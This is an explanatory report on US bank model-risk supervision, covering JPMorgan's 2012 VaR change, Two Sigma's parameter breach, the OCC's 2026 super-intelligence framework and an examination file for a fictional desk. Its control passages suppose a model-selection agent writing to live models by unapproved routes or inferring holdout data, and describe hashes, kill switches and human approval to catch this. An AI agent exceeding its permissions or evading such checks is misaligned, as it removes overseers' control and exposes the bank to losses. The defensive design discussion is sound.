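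A new VaR model can increase losses without anyone breaking a limit. A replacement model that halved the volatility forecast would let the fictional desk, at its original scale, hold $200 million of stock instead of $100 million under the same VaR limit. Traders under pressure to stay within a limit therefore have reason to welcome a model that reports less risk. Nine months before JPMorgan changed its model, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had warned in SR 11-7 that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage.

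According to Better Markets, Douglas Braunstein, then the bank's chief financial officer, told the SEC in a letter of 3 December 2012 that the bank had made an "interim change" in the first quarter. He argued that because the bank had reversed it before filing its quarterly report in May, it was not a model change of the kind that disclosure law covers. Whether or not that is right as law, it is a poor rule for controlling models. A bank that compares its model only at the start and end of each quarter will miss a model that was replaced and then restored, even though traders took positions based on the replacement's figures.

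An audit trail would have established the dates, the approvers and the VaR under each version on every day. Running both models side by side would have shown risk managers at once how much of any fall in reported risk came from the model and how much from the positions. But a complete trail would not by itself have stopped the change. Braunstein's letter describes it as the bank's own adjustment to its own model, so the trail would have recorded it as approved. Stopping it would have required a reviewer with the willingness and authority to reject a lower VaR figure.

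JPMorgan Chase entered into consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC over the episode on 14 January 2013, according to a filing it made that month. Many of the actions the orders required matched the recommendations of the bank's own task force and a board committee.

### Two Sigma's live parameters

In January 2025 the SEC penalised Two Sigma, a US investment firm that trades with computer models, over access weaknesses that the firm knew about and that let an employee change the parameters of live models without authority. Two Sigma is not a bank, so neither version of the bank guidance applied.

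An audit trail helps most after such an event. If each entry shows who changed which parameter and when, the firm can rerun its models with the approved values and identify the trades clients would not otherwise have made. A daily report of changes without a matching approval could also expose the employee within a day. Both uses require the trail to cover parameters. SR 11-7's clause on change control was about the code that implements a model, and a firm can guard its code closely while keeping parameters in a separate file or database that many people can edit. Any of them could then change how the model trades without changing the code.

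Blocking an unauthorised change, rather than just recording it, requires a permission system that rejects the edit or a trading program that checks the model before using it. Each morning, the program could calculate a hash of the model file and all its parameters, compare it with the hash in the latest approval, and switch to the fallback if they differ. Better records would not have made the firm act, because it already knew about the weaknesses and needed to make someone responsible for fixing them by a deadline.

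A selection agent with write access to live parameters is in the same position as that employee, except that it can make changes every night and can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal. The fictional desk should not give its agent this access. Instead, the agent submits each proposed change to a separate deployment program, which runs the checks for that class of change, looks for the required approval and installs the file. If the agent finds another way to write to the live model, the next morning's hash won't match and the desk will trade on the 60-day formula.

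## What examiners ask for and what they can enforce

Bank examiners can ask the fictional desk for far more than they can enforce. Suppose the bank has a national charter, which makes the OCC its main supervisor. Federal law lets OCC examiners inspect all of the bank's affairs, so the desk must hand over any trial log, validation report or change record it has. Criticising the bank for a record it never made is much harder. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and since August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC have directed their examiners towards material financial risk and away from faults in process and documentation.

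### The OCC's framework for super intelligence

The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) on 4 November 2026 to help examiners evaluate banks' use of super intelligence (SI) in ordinary business. It defines SI as the technologies that agencies used to call artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Both boosted trees and language models fit that definition, but the OCC leaves non-generative, non-agentic models mainly to SR 26-2. The new framework therefore matters more for the desk's agent than for the model the agent chose. The OCC prepared the text with the help of SI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

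Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. So an examiner cannot write that the desk failed the component on testing. But the framework can influence what the examiner asks, and the examiner may learn something from the answers that the OCC can act on under other law. The OCC still expects every activity, traditional or novel, to be safe, sound and lawful.

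The framework has sixteen components in six groups, and two components appear in two groups each. The questions in the last column are illustrations for this desk and do not come from the OCC.

| Group | Components | A question for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May the agent only propose models, or also install them? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much could the bank lose if the agent picked a bad model? |
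| Control | Human approval and monitoring; model risk management; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance | What stops the agent from reading the holdout data? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls (again); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who answers for the agent's choices? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity (again) | What does the desk trade on if the agent fails? |
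| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that last night's controls worked? |

The OCC's main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a use by its consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the decision the bank has handed to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same logic, a grid-search script that deploys the model it selects could need tighter control than a leading language model whose proposals a person must approve.

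That example also implies a broad definition of an agent. If the desk's sizing program sends its own orders, it may be an agent in the OCC's sense, even though it only divides one number by another. This gives a bank only a weak argument that its whole trading system is agentic and so outside SR 26-2, because three agencies wrote that exclusion in April and only the OCC issued the example, seven months later.

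### The components that matter for a selection agent

The component on permitted use is the easiest to apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by a law firm, a bank may document several things before deployment and after each material change:

- what the system is designed to do and what it is not designed to do
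- who or what may start it
- which data and systems it may access, and what actions it could take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

The desk's search plan already covers the purpose and the permitted data. It doesn't specify when someone must stop the agent or who may start it, which matters once a scheduler runs it every night. It also lacks an entry for what the agent is not designed to do. An entry such as "Not for choosing VaR models" would have warned the bank before it used a model ranked by Sharpe ratio for VaR.

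The OCC suggests that some of the usual model risk management principles may be instructive for SI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to the potential consequences, the rate of change, non-determinism, and reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. All four apply to the desk's agent. Non-determinism is a reason to repeat a search before trusting it, as the validator did with ten reruns. A vendor's updates are a reason to repeat the process tests. But "adapt" can also mean "reduce", and a bank could argue that it has no time for independent review when an agent changes its model every night. SR 26-2 is ambiguous about frequent changes in the same way.

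The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. A person in the loop approves an output before anyone uses it, and a person on the loop monitors the system with the authority and practical ability to intervene. The desk needs a person on the loop for automatic refits and a person in the loop for feature replacements. Practical ability is harder to ensure than authority. If the agent installs a model at 3 a.m. and the market opens at 9.30, a risk manager who reads the report at 10 is too late to stop a bad model before the open, even with the authority to do so.

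The framework covers monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The desk's 60-day average of squared ratios monitors average performance. It would not protect against a single absurd forecast, so the desk also needs the morning comparison with the benchmark and a hard position limit.

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may vary with how material the use is. An examiner following this approach would expect little testing of an agent that supplies ideas to one small desk, but much more if the same agent supplied the bank's VaR.

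Documentation and auditability, like internal audit and independent challenge, belong to the assurance group, which concerns evidence that controls continue to work. For this desk, that evidence would include the trial log, the data store's nightly record of blocked reads and the result of each morning's hash check. The OCC lists both components separately from model risk management, so an examiner can ask for the agent's records without first deciding whether the agent is a model. The documentation component is less than a page long, so much will depend on the examiner's judgement.

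### What examiners have been asking

Examiners were asking about AI months before the framework appeared. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that financial regulators oversaw AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations, according to PYMNTS. A June Reuters report based on unnamed sources, published in The Daily Record as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), describes what OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks. One source said AI came up in every examination.

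Examiners wanted to know whether AI tools could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. Their main concern was privacy and confidentiality, but the desk has the same problem with its 250 holdout days. The data store's record can show that the agent never opened the holdout file, but it is harder to show that the agent inferred nothing from scores someone else calculated on those days.

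They also asked whether banks had "kill switches" and who had the authority to use them. The desk can answer with the written policy that lets the risk department suspend the agent. Their questions about vendors also covered subcontractors and exit plans if a vendor had a safety breach. For the desk, subcontractors might include a cloud company that hosts the language model. The 60-day benchmark is the desk's exit plan for its forecasts.

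Examiners asked banks to map their higher-risk uses, and the reported examples were lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, not trading. None of the reported questions concerned how a bank had chosen a model or what it had rejected. The sources described the exercise as information gathering. A desk that prepares only for the reported questions would be able to explain its agent's permissions well but would have nothing prepared on how the agent searched for a model.

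*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks more pointed questions about advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The question about Chinese technology could be awkward for this desk. If it ran Qwen3 on the bank's own servers to get repeatable outputs, its search would be easier to audit, but it would find it harder to defend its choice of supplier, the Chinese company Alibaba.

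The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released the state examiners' guide that Pape reported on, which contains questions, document requests and risk tiers. It was released on 16 September 2026 for examinations of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the states acted without waiting for a comprehensive federal rule. In November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reported that AI was becoming part of routine state supervision, with more concrete expectations for how firms document their use of it.

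The desk's bank has a national charter, so state examiners would not use the guide on it. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. If that supervisor is the FDIC, a state examiner could request a document that the bank doesn't have, while the federal examiner would have little basis for objecting to its absence.

### The August 2026 standards

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank for poor records. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that the agencies were restricting supervisory warnings and enforcement actions. The agencies said the standards would focus examiners on material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns". *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported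 that they also limited supervisory lookbacks, which are usually reviews of past business to find the effects of a fault.

The best-known warning is a "matter requiring attention", a written finding of a problem that the bank has to correct. While SR 11-7 was in force, examiners issued these findings for gaps such as missing evidence of independent validation or too little testing of rival models. They could plausibly have issued one for a missing trial log too.

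The change also affects the exception for unsafe or unsound practices in footnote 1 of SR 26-2. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC had proposed defining such a practice as an imprudent one that has materially harmed a bank's finances or is likely to. Under that definition, an examiner needs an actual or likely loss that is significant for the whole bank.

### A profitable model with a poor audit trail

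Suppose the desk has traded with candidate 137 for a year at a fifth of the planned size and made $5 million, about what a true Sharpe ratio of 1.6 would produce. The desk's records are poor. The job scheduler shows 230 training jobs, but the trial log has only 200 entries. Half the later changes have no named approver, and nobody kept the validated copy of the model.

No US rule required the bank to log the rejected candidates, so the examiner has to show that the gaps in the log create a material financial risk. That is nearly impossible for a desk this small. If the bank has $20 billion of capital and the desk can hold at most $25 million of stock, a 40% fall in the value of that stock would cost the bank $10 million, or 0.05% of its capital. The examiner could mention the gaps to management but would probably have no grounds for a formal finding.

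The answer changes if nothing outside the agent's control enforces the $25 million limit. The sizing rule divides the desk's target of $200,000 by the volatility forecast. If a refit produced forecasts in the wrong units, so that 1% became 0.01%, the rule would set a position of $2 billion in stock. A 10% fall in the market would then lose $200 million, or 1% of the bank's capital. People could disagree about whether 1% is material, but the fault would clearly be a financial risk as well as a documentation problem. An examiner would therefore learn more from testing the limit than from counting log entries. The most useful number is the largest position the agent's permissions would allow, whatever the desk holds that day.

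Repetition can also make a small fault material. If 50 desks used the same agent at the original scale of $100 million each, they would hold $5 billion of stock, and a 20% fall would cost 5% of capital. A shared feature that understated volatility would make all 50 holdings too large at the same time. Without trial logs and feature lists, the bank could not quickly find out which desks used the feature, so poor records would add to the financial risk by keeping the bank exposed for longer.

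The desk's profit should not reassure the examiner much. A strategy with no skill has about an even chance of beating cash in any one year, so among 32 such strategies, one on average will beat it five years in a row. The desk could see a warning before it risked any money, because candidate 137's deflated Sharpe ratio, calculated using the 200 trials in the log, was only 0.67. If the log is incomplete, the examiner cannot rely on that ratio and has only the profit as evidence.

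### The argument over restraint

Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI. In a May speech quoted by The Daily Record, she said supervisors should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". The sources in the same report doubted that detailed guidance could keep up with the technology. If they are right, an examiner who enforces a fixed list of documents might soon be asking for the wrong ones.

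The desk's own history also shows that complete records don't guarantee a good model. Candidate 137 had a complete trial log when the validator rejected it for VaR, yet it forecast risk worse than a one-line formula. An examiner with a week at a $200 billion bank can find larger dangers than problems in one desk's log. A bank that fears written findings may also spend its money on documents instead of tests.

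The objection Law360 reported from the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat is strongest for cyber risk, which the article's headline emphasises. An intruder can exploit a weak control and cause a large loss within hours, whereas a capped trading desk usually loses money more slowly. An examiner who has to wait until material harm is likely may therefore act too late to stop an intrusion.

The American Banker opinion article that criticised the gap left by SR 26-2 predicts that examiners will keep asking banks, on grounds of safety and soundness, how they monitor, test and challenge their agents. It argues that banks can choose how to answer but must have an answer. That has been less certain since August. Harker may be right that examiners have the tools they need, but the OCC and the FDIC have limited when their examiners can use them. The same article notes that Enron had a risk committee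 and WorldCom had internal audit, but that these controls existed on paper and had no power to challenge anyone. These examples support the critics' demand for real challenge, but they equally support the agencies' view that paperwork is a poor measure of safety.

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 also leave open whether examiners should act only on material financial harm. An examiner limited to such harm might have let the bank's change to its VaR model pass in January, because the flawed process had not yet caused a loss. But SR 11-7, which includes provisions on documentation, had already been in force for nine months and did not prevent the change.

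Restraint has a particular drawback when an agent chooses the model. An examiner can interview a human developer who kept poor notes but has no such fallback with an agent, so a decision missing from the records is usually lost. The August standards are reasonable for a small desk with a hard limit, but less so for an agent that can act without approval and has no outside limit on the size of its actions. The agencies could treat a bank's inability to reconstruct what such an agent did as a financial risk in itself. That would be consistent with the OCC's principle that controls should reflect consequences and the transfer of agency.

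### The examination file

In the table below, "prudent" means that no US rule specifically requires the item, though an examiner may ask for it and guidance may recommend it. The London and Frankfurt entries refer to the binding trading rules in RTS 6.

| Item | What it holds for the desk | Required or prudent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Index and list of gaps | Where each record is, who wrote it and what is missing | Prudent |
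| 2. Inventory entries | One for candidate 137 and one for the agent, each with an owner, purpose and restrictions | Prudent |
| 3. Statement of permitted use | The agent's data, tools and permitted actions, and who may start or suspend it | Prudent |
| 4. Search plan | Candidate space, metric, budget and stopping rule, dated before the first run | Prudent; London and Frankfurt require a defined development and testing method |
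| 5. Trial log and job count | All 200 candidates, with the scheduler's separate count | Prudent |
| 6. Reproduction package | Data snapshot, code, settings, random seed and model file, with hashes | Prudent |
| 7. Evidence against luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio, placebo searches and every look at the holdout data | Prudent |
| 8. Validation report | Tests, the rejection for VaR and the limits on trading use | Validation is required for a model that determines market-risk capital; otherwise prudent. London and Frankfurt require a separate annual validation report |
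| 9. Change records | Date, nature, maker and approver of each change, with the distance from the validated version | Prudent in the US; London and Frankfurt require the date, nature, maker and approver of material software changes |
| 10. VaR back-tests | Daily VaR from the 60-day formula against actual and hypothetical results | Required if the VaR determines capital; otherwise prudent |
| 11. Forecast monitoring | The three stored forecasts, alarms and traders' overrides | Prudent |
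| 12. Position and order limits | The $25 million cap, with proof that the agent cannot change it | Prudent for the bank; the US broker must have and document its own order controls. London and Frankfurt require limits from the trading firm |
| 13. Suspension and fallback | Names of those who can stop the agent, and results of the last practice day on the benchmark | Prudent |
| 14. Vendor file | Contract, language-model versions, subcontractors and exit plan | Prudent |

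The OCC's heightened standards for certain large national banks (OCC, 2023) could strengthen the items on independent review and limits. They cover the roles of front-line units, independent risk management and internal audit, as well as the risk limits of front-line units. They do not specifically address model searches, but the OCC can require a covered bank that falls short to submit a compliance plan. Coverage depends on the bank's size, so the example's bank would need to check the current asset threshold.

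The bank should put the list of gaps first, because an examiner who finds the 30 unexplained jobs without help will trust the rest of the file less. It can then offer to retrain candidate 137 from the stored package while the examiner watches, which takes a few minutes and shows that the model in the file is the one the desk approved. The desk should not fill in the missing log entries and present them as originals. No US rule required those entries, but making a false entry in a national bank's records with intent to deceive an examiner is a federal crime.
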